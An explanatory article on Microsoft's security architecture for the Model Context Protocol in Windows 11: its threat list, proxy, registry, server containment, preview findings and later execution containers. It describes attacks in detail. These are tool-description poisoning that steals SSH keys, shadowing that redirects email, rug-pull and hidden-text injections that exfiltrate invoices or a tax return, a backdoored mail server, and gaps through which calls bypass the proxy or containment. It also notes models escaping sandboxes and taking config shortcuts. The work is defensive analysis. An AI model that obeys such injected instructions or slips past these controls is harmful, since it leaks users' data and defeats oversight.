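# Microsoft's security architecture for the Model Context Protocol on Windows

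## What MCP is and which attacks worried Microsoft

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call external tools, such as programs that search files, query a database or send email. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. Microsoft announced native support for MCP in Windows 11 at its Build developer conference on 19 May 2025. Microsoft wanted to let AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, work with the operating system and the applications on it.

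Microsoft's *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025) announced a registry where agents could find the MCP servers installed on a PC, and built-in servers for the file system, window management and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Microsoft released nothing to ordinary users that day, but promised selected partners a private preview in the following months, with agents' access to servers off by default. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and Figma as collaborators and joined the protocol's steering committee with its subsidiary GitHub, as SiliconANGLE's *AI agents unleashed in Windows with Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported. The Verge, in an article that BusinessGhana reposted, described a demonstration in which the search application Perplexity found the file-system server through the registry and used it to search a user's documents.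 Without the server, the user would have had to select the folders by hand.

On the same day, David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for enterprise and operating-system security, described the threats and a security design in a blog post, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025). His responsibilities include security engineering for Windows, Xbox, Windows Server and the Azure operating system, as well as the company's offensive security research team, according to a conference biography, Microsoft's *David DWIZZZLE Weston*.

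### How an agent calls a tool

MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools, and it may run on the same machine as the host. The host creates a client for each server to hold the connection and send requests. In an example from the project's own overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Visual Studio Code creates one client for a server that the company Sentry runs on its platform and another for a file-system server on the user's machine. Local servers usually exchange messages with the host through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program, while remote servers use HTTP. Weston's summary of the protocol as "essentially JSON-RPC over HTTP" leaves out the local case. In JSON-RPC, a request names a method and its arguments, and the reply carries the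 same identifying number as the request.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, uses a weather service as its example. The client sends the request `tools/list`, and the server returns a list with one entry for each tool. The entry for `get_weather` contains the tool's name, a one-sentence description in plain English, and a schema that requires one argument, a city name or zip code. The host merges the lists from all its servers and supplies them to the language model. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a request for `get_weather` with "New York" as the argument. The host intercepts the request and routes it to the right client, which sends `tools/call` to the server. The server returns a short text with the temperature and cloud cover. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

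When Weston wrote, clients and servers opened with a handshake and could then maintain a session. The version of 28 July 2026 drops both, so each request is independent of the others, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Listing and calling still work as just described.

The model has no connection to the server and only receives and produces text. Its input must include tool descriptions, which it uses to choose tools, and tool results, which it uses to answer. The user's question therefore arrives in the same input as tool descriptions written by strangers and the contents of any web page or email a tool has fetched. Models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged in a March post on tool metadata.

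Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But this separation applies to the connections, and the model's input still contains the descriptions from every server together.

### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means feeding a language model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or developer. An attacker can type the text into a chat or, in the indirect form, hide it in a document, web page or email that someone's AI application later processes. Microsoft calls the indirect form cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), published three weeks before Build, defines it as an attack in which the system mistakes the embedded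 instructions for valid commands from the user.

In research, tool poisoning usually means hiding instructions in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. Its researchers built a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's MCP configuration file and private SSH key (a file that grants access to other computers) before using the tool, and to pass the contents along in an additional argument called `sidenote`. The model was also instructed to cover this with a detailed explanation of arithmetic. Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not display the full argument, so the key was not visible.

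Invariant Labs described two extensions of the attack. In a "rug pull", the operator of a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In "shadowing", the description of one tool contains instructions about another. To demonstrate shadowing, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to their own server, which offered a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description included a false rule about how email had to be addressed. Cursor then sent all the emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user did not have to use the adding tool for the attack to work, because its description was already in the model's input.

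Weston uses "tool poisoning" more broadly, to cover unvetted or low-quality servers that expose dangerous functions or help an attacker gain privileges. His entry does not mention tool descriptions, although Microsoft's April post had adopted Invariant's meaning. The difference affects how to read any claim of protection, because a reviewer can keep a server with a dangerous function off an approved list, but the adding tool had no dangerous function, only harmful text in its description.

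A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argued in April 2025 that language models are extremely vulnerable to this because they will trust any text that is convincing enough, while their tools act for the user. In the Model Context Protocol project's security guide, the term refers to a narrower authorization problem in servers that act as proxies. Weston is concerned with the general problem, in which untrusted text enters the prompt and an agent with the user's rights acts on it.

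### The eight threats

Weston's list has eight entries, drawn from research inside and outside Microsoft. Cross-prompt injection is an attack on the model. Command injection, limited security review and tool poisoning in Weston's broad sense involve flaws in servers. Authentication gaps, credential leakage, lack of containment and registry risk are weaknesses in the controls around the model and the servers.

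Weston warns that in cross-prompt injection, malicious content in documents or user interface elements could lead to data theft or malware installation. The March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration in which researchers put hostile text in the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server supplied the text, and a tool for running code on the local machine provided the means to act on it. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Users assemble it without noticing as they add servers one at a time, and a security review of each server alone would not reveal it.

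Command injection is much older than language models. If a server pastes a file name it receives into a command line, an attacker can add a second command after the file name and the server will run that too. Under MCP, the model supplies the argument and may have composed it after reading a poisoned document, so the attacker needs no direct connection to the vulnerable server. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but compliance is up to each author. Weston's complaint about limited review is that developers produce many servers quickly and with minimal security checks. The protocol architects' first design principle was that servers should be extremely easy to build, which also attracts authors with little experience of defending a program against hostile input. Tool poisoning, as Weston describes it, raises the same worry for users, because a server of unknown quality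 may offer an agent more power than it should.

Weston called the protocol's standards for authentication, by which client and server verify each other's identity, "new and inconsistently adopted". OAuth, the common web standard that gives a program a limited access token instead of the user's password, was optional, and developers were improvising alternatives. The problem persisted a year later, at least for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, 2026) found pervasive weaknesses, and reporting them led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

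Credential leakage and lack of containment both stem from the way desktop programs run. An agent that starts with the user's full privileges can open whatever the user can open, including the files where other programs keep their tokens. The configuration file in Invariant's experiment was one of these. Weston warns that without isolation, a compromised agent can affect the whole user session or the system. The damage an injection does depends on how much the agent could already reach.

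The last gap concerns distribution. A public registry that accepts any server could spread malware. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, point to the package registries npm and PyPI, from which programmers download shared code. Both grew through openness, until malicious packages forced stronger signing and checks on publishers. Vetting at the door does not settle the matter, however, because approved software changes. Microsoft's incident-response team later worked through such a case for a cloud-based agent in a finance department:

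1. The department approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details.
2. A developer at the supplier updates only the tool's description, adding an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each call.
3. The update takes effect without a new approval.
4. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent sends the summary along with the query, and the server returns a normal-looking answer while passing the invoices to the attacker.

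The agent had permission for every step, and fixing bugs in the server's code would not have prevented the attack. In Weston's list, it counts as an attack on the model that exploited a weakness in the supply chain.

### Why Microsoft treats the model as untrusted

Security engineers usually check whatever comes from components they don't trust, and Weston counted the model among those components. "We're considering large language models as untrusted," he told The Verge, because developers can train them on untrusted data and they are open to cross-prompt injection. The blog post also treats a model's input and training data as untrusted. Under this assumption, the rest of the system should stay safe not only when the model makes a mistake, but even when its output is exactly what an attacker wanted.

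Weston justifies the position by comparing what a successful injection could do in each setting. In a simple chat application, it might produce a jailbreak, in which the model ignores its safety rules, or leak data from the application's memory. With MCP, the result could be "full remote code execution", in which a remote attacker runs programs of their choice on the victim's computer. Weston ranks this as the highest-severity attack. A chat application displays the model's output, whereas an MCP host turns some of that output into tool calls. If one of the available tools can write a program to disk or run a command, the attacker's text can cause code to run.

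Whether this happens depends on the agent's tools. An agent whose only server reports the weather gives an attacker very little to exploit. But Microsoft was planning servers for the file system and for a Linux environment, so the severe case was realistic for Windows. Less dramatic outcomes are also serious. In a July 2025 post on its defences against indirect injection, Microsoft (2025) described outcomes ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

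### Why put the controls in the operating system

MCP leaves most security decisions to the host. The host enforces policy and obtains consent, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval in the host as the main line of defence and often the only one, and report that many vendors leave further hardening to integrators or end users. A PC with several agents would therefore have several approval dialogs of varying quality, several sets of rules about which servers to trust, and several logs, if the developers kept any. An approval dialog can fail badly, as Cursor's did when it left the SSH key out of view.

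Windows already controls programs' access to files, devices and network connections. It can verify who signed a program, run it under a restricted account and record its actions. A check at this level applies to every agent that passes through it, whoever wrote the agent, and works even if the model fails to detect the attack. The Model Context Protocol project similarly warns against relying on tool labels, since a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files. For a guarantee against data theft, it recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited set of resources. Weston's design follows this reasoning with a Windows proxy between clients and servers, user approval, a registry with entry requirements, and isolation of the servers.

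Windows' own history gives reason for caution. DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* compared the plan with COM, Microsoft's long-standing system for letting one program automate another. Attackers widely abused two technologies from that family, ActiveX in Internet Explorer and OLE Automation in Office. Native MCP support would likewise give many applications a standard way to act on one another, and a weakness in the shared layer would affect all of them.

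An operating system also has only the call to inspect. A request to read a document looks the same whether the user wanted the document or hidden text in an email prompted the model to ask for it. Gaire and colleagues point out that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind a JSON-RPC message. The same limit applies to a proxy in Windows unless it has another source of information about what the user asked for.

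## The design announced in May 2025

Weston's post for Microsoft is best read as a design document. He wrote mostly in the future tense, saying that Windows 11 "will provide" the controls. The post is short and leaves many details open.

Weston started from three principles. All server developers must meet baseline security requirements, including signed code and a unique identity for each server. The user must control security-sensitive operations, so Windows has to show the user changes to the operating system and access to data or credentials, and record what agents do. Servers should also have only the privileges they need, which limits the damage from an attack on one of them. Weston qualified this last principle by saying that Windows would isolate servers "where applicable", but he did not explain where that would be.

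### The four controls

Ordinarily an MCP client talks to a server directly. In Weston's design, all messages between them pass through a trusted Windows proxy. He listed the proxy's functions without specifying their order, but it would have to handle an agent's request to read a file in roughly these steps. First it establishes which client is calling and which server the call is for (authentication). Next it checks whether that client may use that tool (authorization) and asks the user for approval if they haven't already given it (consent). Then it passes the request on and records it (audit). Security products could watch the traffic there and respond to an attack. The design also addresses the inconsistent authentication Weston complained about, because developers would no longer each have to improvise a scheme.

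Each approval covers one client's use of one tool. If a user lets Perplexity search files, that approval doesn't let another agent search them or let Perplexity use a separate tool to delete them. Weston also promised "per-resource granularity", which presumably means an approval could cover one folder instead of the whole disk, though he did not define a resource. The Verge's reporter saw early approval prompts in a demonstration, according to BusinessGhana's *Windows is getting support for the USB C of AI apps*. Weston compared them to a web app asking for the user's location and conceded that showing them too often would annoy people.

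Microsoft's registry would list only servers that met the baseline, a stricter requirement than that of the protocol's own public registry. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) found that the public registry required publishers to prove only that they owned a GitHub repository or a web domain, with no code review, security audit or malware scan. Microsoft's registry would control which servers agents could discover, but Weston did not explain what would happen to servers outside it. A client can start a local server program itself and exchange text with it, and unless Windows prevents this, those messages never reach the proxy.

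Runtime isolation limits what a server can do while it runs. Each server declares the privileges it needs, the user decides which to grant, and Windows enforces the limits. A server for searching documents might get read access to one folder and no network connection. An attacker who takes over the server is subject to the same limits.

### The five entry requirements

To appear in the registry, a server would need signed code, a package identity, tool definitions that cannot change at runtime, security testing of its exposed interfaces, and a declaration of the privileges it requires.

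A signature lets Windows check who published a server and whether anyone has altered the files since. It also allows revocation, so Windows can stop trusting a server that turns out to be harmful. Package identity is the unique identity that Windows gives an application installed from a signed package. Windows can attach approvals, restrictions and log entries to that identity, which makes it harder for one program to pass itself off as another.

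The security company Koi exposed a server, postmark-mcp, that would have tested both requirements. It let AI assistants send email and drew about 1,500 downloads a week. The server worked properly for fifteen versions, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. The developer had taken the code from the official repository of Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name. Signed packages would have made it easier to tell the two publishers apart. But the developer used his real name and had a respectable GitHub profile, so a signature would have identified a real person without making the code safer. Revocation would have been more useful. The developer deleted the package from the download site when Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already installed.

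MCP normally lets servers change their list of tools while running, and its specification includes a notification for telling clients about the change. The rule on fixed definitions restricts this. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists agents' ability to call new tools at runtime among the protocol's risks. Weston's rule blocks the rug pull. Invariant Labs had recommended a similar remedy, in which clients pin a server's version and compare a hash, a short fingerprint of the description, before each use. But the rule applies only at runtime, so a developer can still put a new description in an ordinary update, and Weston did not specify whether an update would need a new review or approval. The rule also covers only definitions, not code, and the developer of postmark-mcp could steal email without changing the description.

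Interface testing is meant to find flaws such as command injection. A tester can send a server hostile file names and see whether it runs them as commands. Weston did not specify who would do the testing or what would count as a pass. Tests are good at finding accidental flaws, but a malicious server can hide harmful behavior until it has passed.

Declared privileges set the limits that isolation enforces. They also let reviewers question unexpected requests, such as a calculator that requests network access. They are less revealing when abuse requires the same privileges as the server's legitimate work. For example, postmark-mcp, an email server, could have truthfully declared that it needed to send email.

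### The claim about tool poisoning

Weston wrote that the five requirements "will prevent classes of attack like tool poisoning". This is partly plausible for tool poisoning in his broad sense, since testing and declared privileges should keep out many careless servers. The claim is weaker for tool poisoning in the usual sense, where instructions are hidden in a tool's description. Fixed definitions stop an attacker from adding such instructions after registration, but not from registering a tool that already contains them.

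Invariant's adding tool could meet several of these requirements. Its developer could sign and package it, and its description would never have to change. An interface test would show that it adds two numbers correctly. Declared privileges are the most likely to stop it, because its server needs a network connection to pass on the stolen SSH key. But they would not stop the shadowing attack, in which the tool's description redirected the user's emails. Those emails left through the trusted mail server, so the adding tool needed no privileges.

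A reviewer who read the descriptions might have caught both attacks. Weston did not list such a review, unless he meant interface testing to cover it. Microsoft's incident-response team later recommended that security reviewers treat descriptions like system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and look for commands that don't belong in documentation. "Prevent" was therefore too strong a word. Microsoft may have softened the post's title for similar reasons. Its overview of the Build announcements, published the same day, links to the post as "Building a safe agentic future on Windows", but the title now has "safer" instead of "safe".

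### A hypothetical attack through two approved tools

Suppose a user has an agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending mail. Both tools come from honest servers in the registry, and the user approved both for this agent weeks ago. Today the user asks for a summary of a supplier's quotation. The document has an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, to find the user's tax return and mail it to an outside address. The model follows the instruction, using the first tool to read the tax return and the second to mail it.

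The registry does not prevent this, because it vets servers, not documents such as the quotation. Isolation does not prevent it either. The file server reads a file in a folder it is allowed to read, the mail server sends a message, and the tax return passes from one to the other through the agent's conversation.

Approval could interrupt the attack at the first call, but only if it is narrow. If the user had approved just the folder of quotations, Windows would refuse to open the tax return or would ask again. Approval for the whole Documents folder would let the call through. The principle of user control might also help, because it requires Windows to surface access to data, but Weston did not say whether that means asking the user beforehand or showing a record afterwards. Only asking beforehand would stop the theft.

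The remaining safeguard is the proxy, which receives two well-formed requests from a known client for approved tools. It logs them, which will help a later investigation, but to stop the mail it would need a rule about recipients, or about sending anything after the agent has opened a private file. Weston promised a place to enforce such rules without saying what they would be. Approving client-tool pairs one at a time does not supply those rules either, since, as the Model Context Protocol project has pointed out, the risk of an email search tool depends on the agent's other tools.

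Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed a closely related attack and checked the proofs by computer. In the example, an agent reads an email and sends a reply that its user, Alice, has approved. The agent also holds private data that it has no reason to send. If Alice's approval covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever the content, an attacker's email can make the model send the private data just before the planned reply. This uses up the approval, so Alice's reply is never sent.

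If Alice instead approves the exact message, the monitor, which stands in for the Windows proxy, blocks any message that differs from it. An attacker who can measure timing can still learn a little. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the reply arrives one step early, which reveals the match.

Approving a client-tool pair resembles the weaker arrangement, and is looser still if the approval lasts beyond one call. The reassuring part of Dongol's result is harder to apply to Windows. The proofs cover agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted and that reach tools only through the monitor, but many agents choose each call as they go. Microsoft does require approval of exact content elsewhere. It explained in a July 2025 post on prompt injection that Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text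 and send it, which means making a decision for every message.

### A compromised server

Isolation protects the user much more when the attacker controls a server. Suppose the quotation in the example is instead a malformed PDF that exploits a bug in the file server and runs the attacker's code there. Without isolation, that code has all the user's rights and can collect login tokens from the browser or install malware. If Windows limits the server to reading the Documents folder and blocks its network access, the code can open the tax return but cannot send it anywhere itself. It can still repeat the earlier attack by hiding an instruction in the text it returns to the model, which works if the model sends the mail.

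Errico and colleagues make the same distinction between attackers who plant text in data that an agent reads and attackers who supply the server and can run code on the user's machine. Isolation defends against such code, but it cannot stop a malicious mail server from copying the mail it handles.

It also covers less than Weston's list of threats. Weston described credential leakage and lack of containment as problems of agents that run with the user's full privileges, yet the control he announced confines servers. An agent that can read files or run commands by itself would keep those abilities. Weston listed threats and controls separately. Matched up, they look roughly like this:

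| Threat | Most relevant controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt injection | Approval, proxy | Misuse of tools the user has already approved |
| Authentication gaps | Proxy | Connections that bypass the proxy |
| Credential leakage | Isolation | Tokens that the agent itself can read |
| Tool poisoning (Weston's sense) | Registry, isolation | Descriptions that were malicious from the start |
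| Lack of containment | Isolation | The agent, and servers where isolation is not "applicable" |
| Limited security review | Registry | Who tests, and how thoroughly |
| Registry and supply chain | Registry | Harmful code in a signed update |
| Command injection | Registry, isolation | Flaws that testing misses, within the server's privileges |

### What Microsoft left for later

Weston closed with a roadmap of four further defences: prompt isolation, dual-LLM validation, runtime policy enforcement and firewall plugins. He did not define them, so readers have to infer what they mean from how Microsoft and other researchers use similar terms.

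Prompt isolation means keeping untrusted text separate from the user's instructions. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, puts random markers around a document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text. It also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

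The dual-LLM pattern, from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), uses a privileged model that takes the user's instructions and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how to keep the two apart. The quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it under a label. The privileged model can then direct a message to that label without seeing the address, which ordinary software fills in.

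In a simpler version, an agent has to find this month's invoices and mail them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice. This kind of separation would keep the hidden instruction in the hypothetical quotation away from any model that could send mail. However, Weston's phrase was "dual-LLM validation", and he may have meant something weaker, such as a second model that checks the first one's output.

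Runtime policy enforcement means checking each action against rules while the agent works. It could enforce the rule missing from the example, that the agent may not send outside mail after opening a private file. Microsoft researchers have developed such a system, FIDES, which labels content by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels at every tool call. Under a blunter rule, the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proved that this also works in the model with a fixed plan, provided that each injection is a single call, but the agent could no longer reply to an email it had just read. Firewall plugins are presumably add-on filters, perhaps from other security companies, that inspect MCP traffic and block suspicious requests.

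The defences most likely to stop the quotation attack were thus planned for later, and Microsoft had not yet delivered the four controls it had announced. Developers in the private preview would have to put their devices in developer mode. Weston warned that some security features might not be "in enforcement mode" during the preview, and that the requirements for servers could change. Microsoft promised customers secure-by-default enforcement with the general release. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) opened a public preview, which let outsiders compare the design with working software.

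## What the Windows preview did, and what followed it

Microsoft opened the public preview at its Ignite conference on 18 November 2025. The announcement, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), renamed the registry the Windows on-device registry (ODR) and called the MCP servers in it agent connectors. Windows came with two connectors, one that let agents find and organize files through File Explorer and one that let them change system settings such as dark mode.

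Only Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unreleased versions of Windows, could try this. Winaero's *Windows 11 Build 26220.7344 (Dev/Beta) Introduces Model Context Protocol* reported the feature in an Insider build, where it stayed off until the user turned on "Experimental agentic features" in the Windows settings. In March 2026, Arrieta Dominguez asked in *Why On Demand Agentic Registry is unable for non Copilot+ PCs?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, why a PC had no `odr.exe`, the program behind the registry. A moderator replied that it existed only in Insider builds.

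Microsoft explained how to register and use servers, but published little about how Windows decides whether to allow a client access. In March, Origin's *ODR* (2026) explained part of this process. Origin's research team reverse-engineered the preview by running `odr.exe` in a debugger and following its internal calls. By then Windows came with eleven MCP servers, including some for launching applications, managing windows and troubleshooting.

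### One call from start to finish

Suppose an AI application wants to use one of the registered servers on the PC. Origin's findings and Microsoft's documentation together give roughly this sequence:

1. The client looks up the server in the registry. When the server was registered, Windows replaced its start command, so the client starts `odr.exe` with the server's name as an argument.
2. `odr.exe` identifies the client. It looks at the process that started it and collects the program's certificate, product name and package identity. It refuses a few programs outright, including Command Prompt and PowerShell.
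3. It checks policy, such as whether an administrator has switched off remote servers, and whether the server's manifest (the file that describes it) is valid.
4. A Windows service looks up whether this user has already allowed this client to use this server.
5. If there is no standing approval, Windows shows a dialog that names the client and the server.
6. `odr.exe` starts the server under a separate user account and passes messages between the two sides. `odr.exe` itself runs under the account of the user who started it.
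7. Windows logs the events along the way.

The preview's proxy handled authentication, authorization, consent and audit, the functions Weston had assigned to it. Origin judged the logging "more than sufficient". One event records the client, the server and whether the user allowed access. About two dozen others cover activity including tool calls, requests to list the servers and the start of `odr.exe`. Microsoft also promised administrators event logs of errors, changes to the registry and agents' use of connectors.

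The checks that Origin traced run before the client reaches the server. Windows logs individual tool calls, but Origin did not describe any rule that examines a call's contents, the kind of rule missing from the quotation example.

The preview also settled a question Weston had left open about servers outside the registry. Origin notes that developers did not have to register their servers. If an application started an unregistered server itself, as MCP hosts ordinarily do, none of these protections applied.

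### Approval by server instead of by tool

In May 2025 Weston had promised approval for each pair of client and tool, but Origin found that approval was less specific. Windows stored the user's decisions in a database with tables for users, clients and servers. A typical record meant that a user had let a particular client use a particular server, and Origin described no entries for individual tools.

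This matters for a server whose tools differ in risk, such as the File Explorer connector, which has some tools that read files and others that change them. When a user lets an agent use the connector to look something up, Windows also lets the agent use the tools that change files. The AI application may prompt the user again before a risky call, but the user then relies on each application's own dialogs, which the Windows design was supposed to improve on.

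Weston's "per-resource granularity" existed in a limited form. The database could record approval for a particular resource, but the only resource type was files, and the only operation was access to "known folders" (standard Windows folders such as Documents and Pictures). A user could not approve just one folder inside Documents.

The dialog let users allow access permanently, and apparently also just once. Microsoft said that Windows would always ask the first time an agent wanted sensitive information. Origin found that after a permanent approval, the check passed without asking again. In the earlier example of the poisoned quotation, a user who had permanently approved the file and mail servers, and had opened the Documents folder to the agent, would see no Windows prompt while the agent emailed out the tax return. Microsoft's announcement featured a similar combination of tools, in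 which Anthropic's Claude finds project documents through File Explorer and writes a summary that can be sent directly through Outlook.

The storage of these approvals was more reassuring because only SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its most privileged services, could open the database files. An agent running with the user's ordinary rights therefore should not be able to approve itself by editing them.

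Origin's work has limits as evidence. The team studied preview software at one stage of development, using its own sample server and a debugger as the client. Some of the features depended on hidden switches. With one of them off, Windows stored consent in the system's configuration registry instead of the database. Origin inferred the meaning of some values from the program's behaviour, called the feature "still very much in its infancy", and said it went deeper than the team had documented. A per-tool check could have existed in a part the team did not describe, or Microsoft could have added one later. Origin set out to explain the mechanism and did not test how well it withstood attacks.

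### What containment kept out and what it let through

Weston had said that Windows would isolate servers "where applicable". Microsoft's documentation for the preview specified that containment applied to every server that came with Windows and every server registered through MSIX, the Windows format for signed application packages. Each ran in an agent session, a separate Windows session under its own user account. Origin found nothing special about this account. The protection comes from the ordinary barrier between user accounts, such as those of two people sharing a family PC.

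A contained server could not directly reach the user's files, settings, credentials, or open applications and windows, and it could not run programs that changed the user's session. This was safer than running a server with the user's full rights, because an attacker who took over a contained server could not directly open the files where other programs keep their login tokens.

The server could still run programs in its own session, write to its own account's files and use the internet. Microsoft's containment guide describes no way to block internet access for a server that doesn't need it. In the earlier example of the malformed PDF, the attacker's code couldn't send out the tax return by itself because its network connection was blocked. In the preview, the code could send it out once the user had granted access to the folder.

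File permissions weakened the separation further. A developer whose server needs the user's files declares the relevant known folders in the server's package. When an AI application, called the host, uses that server, Windows asks the user for permission. But Windows grants this permission to the host, so every server the host uses gains access.

Suppose an application uses one server for searching documents and another for weather reports. The user grants access to Documents because the search server needs it, and the weather server can now read Documents too. If the weather server is malicious, it can copy the files and send them over the internet directly, without using prompt injection to manipulate the model. The user has no reason to expect this, because the weather server never asked for files. Microsoft stated the rule in a note to developers but did not explain the choice. The rule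 reduces the number of permission prompts, which Weston had worried would annoy people, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that each server should have only the privileges it needs.

Microsoft did not contain every kind of server. MCP bundles, which developers use to distribute a server as a single file, could not run in an agent session. The November announcement had presented bundles as an alternative to MSIX packages, but by default agents could not find directly installed bundles in the registry. Users had to turn on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors" to make them available. Microsoft offered the setting for testing and warned that it could expose the device to additional threats.

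Contained servers also had to be Windows executables (`.exe` files). Many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript programs, so their developers would have to convert and package them first. Asking users to reduce protections was less work for developers.

### What a server had to pass to be listed

In November Microsoft again promised that the registry would return only connectors that met its criteria, but the criteria had changed. Here are the five requirements from May 2025 beside what the preview required of a packaged local server:

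| Requirement in May 2025 | Public preview |
|---|---|
| Signed code | Required |
| Package identity | Required |
| Tool definitions that cannot change at runtime | A fixed tool list in the server's manifest |
| Security testing of exposed interfaces | Not among the published criteria |
| Declared privileges | Required in the package |

To provide the fixed list, the developer puts the server's response to `tools/list` in the manifest. For the File Explorer connector, this includes a tool called `get_file_details`, its one-line description and the file path it needs as an argument. Origin found that `odr.exe` checks for this response before going further. The field's name, `static_responses`, suggests that Windows gives clients the stored list instead of querying the running server. If so, a server could not change a tool's description during a session, and the simplest kind of rug pull would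 fail, at least until the next update.

The important omission is testing, and Microsoft's registration guide does not include a security review either. Windows registers the server automatically when the user installs its package and removes it when the user uninstalls it. No reviewer reads the tool descriptions or tries hostile inputs during this process. A listing therefore meant that Windows could identify the publisher, had a declaration of the server's capabilities and would run the server in containment, not that an expert had found the server safe. Invariant's adding tool could have met all three criteria.

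Remote servers had even fewer checks to pass. According to Microsoft's guide to manual registration, a developer registers one by giving `odr.exe` its web address. In Origin's listing, a test entry for a remote server contained little more than a name and an address, with no package or tool definitions. Windows cannot put a program running on another company's computers into an agent session. Nothing in such an entry would have stopped the supplier in the finance department's case from changing the tool's description after approval.

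Microsoft said that the proxy would authenticate clients, enforce permissions and log interactions for remote as well as local servers. Administrators could also block remote connectors altogether, though Origin found that Windows allowed them by default.

Administrators could also use Group Policy or Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company PCs, to turn local connectors on or off for a whole device and set a minimum security level for them. Some of these settings were still in development and worked only in Insider builds. In November, Microsoft put off policy support for MCP bundles to the following months and more advanced controls to later in 2026.

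### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's next major step was a different product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). The company announced an early preview in *Windows platform security for AI agents*, published on 2 June 2026. A developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations a piece of software may use, and MXC has the operating system enforce it.

MXC initially offered two kinds of confinement. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session. It is fast, and Microsoft recommended it for coding agents, which constantly write and run small programs. GitHub adopted it early for its command-line coding agent. Session isolation runs the software in a separate Windows session with its own account, much like the agent sessions for MCP servers. It blocks an agent's access to the user's desktop and clipboard and lets Windows attribute the agent's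 actions to the agent instead of the user.

The June version was unfinished. Microsoft's project page on GitHub listed filtering by network host as not yet supported on Windows, and session isolation required an Insider build. Microsoft acknowledged that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes. For riskier work, it planned to use very small virtual machines, which rely on the processor's hardware protections to separate the agent from the rest of the PC.

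MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's code and read, but not change, the live server's configuration. If the model tries to change the configuration as a shortcut, the container is designed to block the attempt. The agent does not control the policy, so it cannot grant itself more access.

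Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw were among the agents that supported MXC at release, and that support in Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come. Microsoft promised that administrators would "soon" be able to manage the containers through Intune policies.

The May 2025 design isolated MCP servers but left the agent with whatever rights it already had. With MXC, developers can now confine the entire agent, or only its plugins, its tools or the code the model writes. An MXC policy can also restrict network destinations, which the documented agent sessions for MCP servers did not do.

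The MCP proxy mediates tool calls, and can check which client is requesting which server and whether the user agreed. MXC instead confines a program by limiting the files and connections available to its code, whatever request or model output led the code to try to use them. It has no list of known servers and does not ask the user to approve a particular tool.

In the quotation example, a policy that confined both the agent and its file tool to the quotations folder would block access to the tax return. But if the agent's normal work required access to the whole Documents folder and a mail service, the policy would permit both steps of the theft. MXC also protects only agents whose developers adopt it, at least until administrators can require it on the PCs they manage.

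### What became of the registry and proxy

The registry and the proxy were still in preview in March 2026, according to Origin and the moderator on Microsoft's forum. Microsoft's overview of MCP on Windows carries an undated notice that the product is prerelease and might change substantially, and Microsoft's page on `odr.exe` has a similar one, also undated. No available source shows that either component has since reached general release, or that Microsoft has withdrawn or redesigned it.

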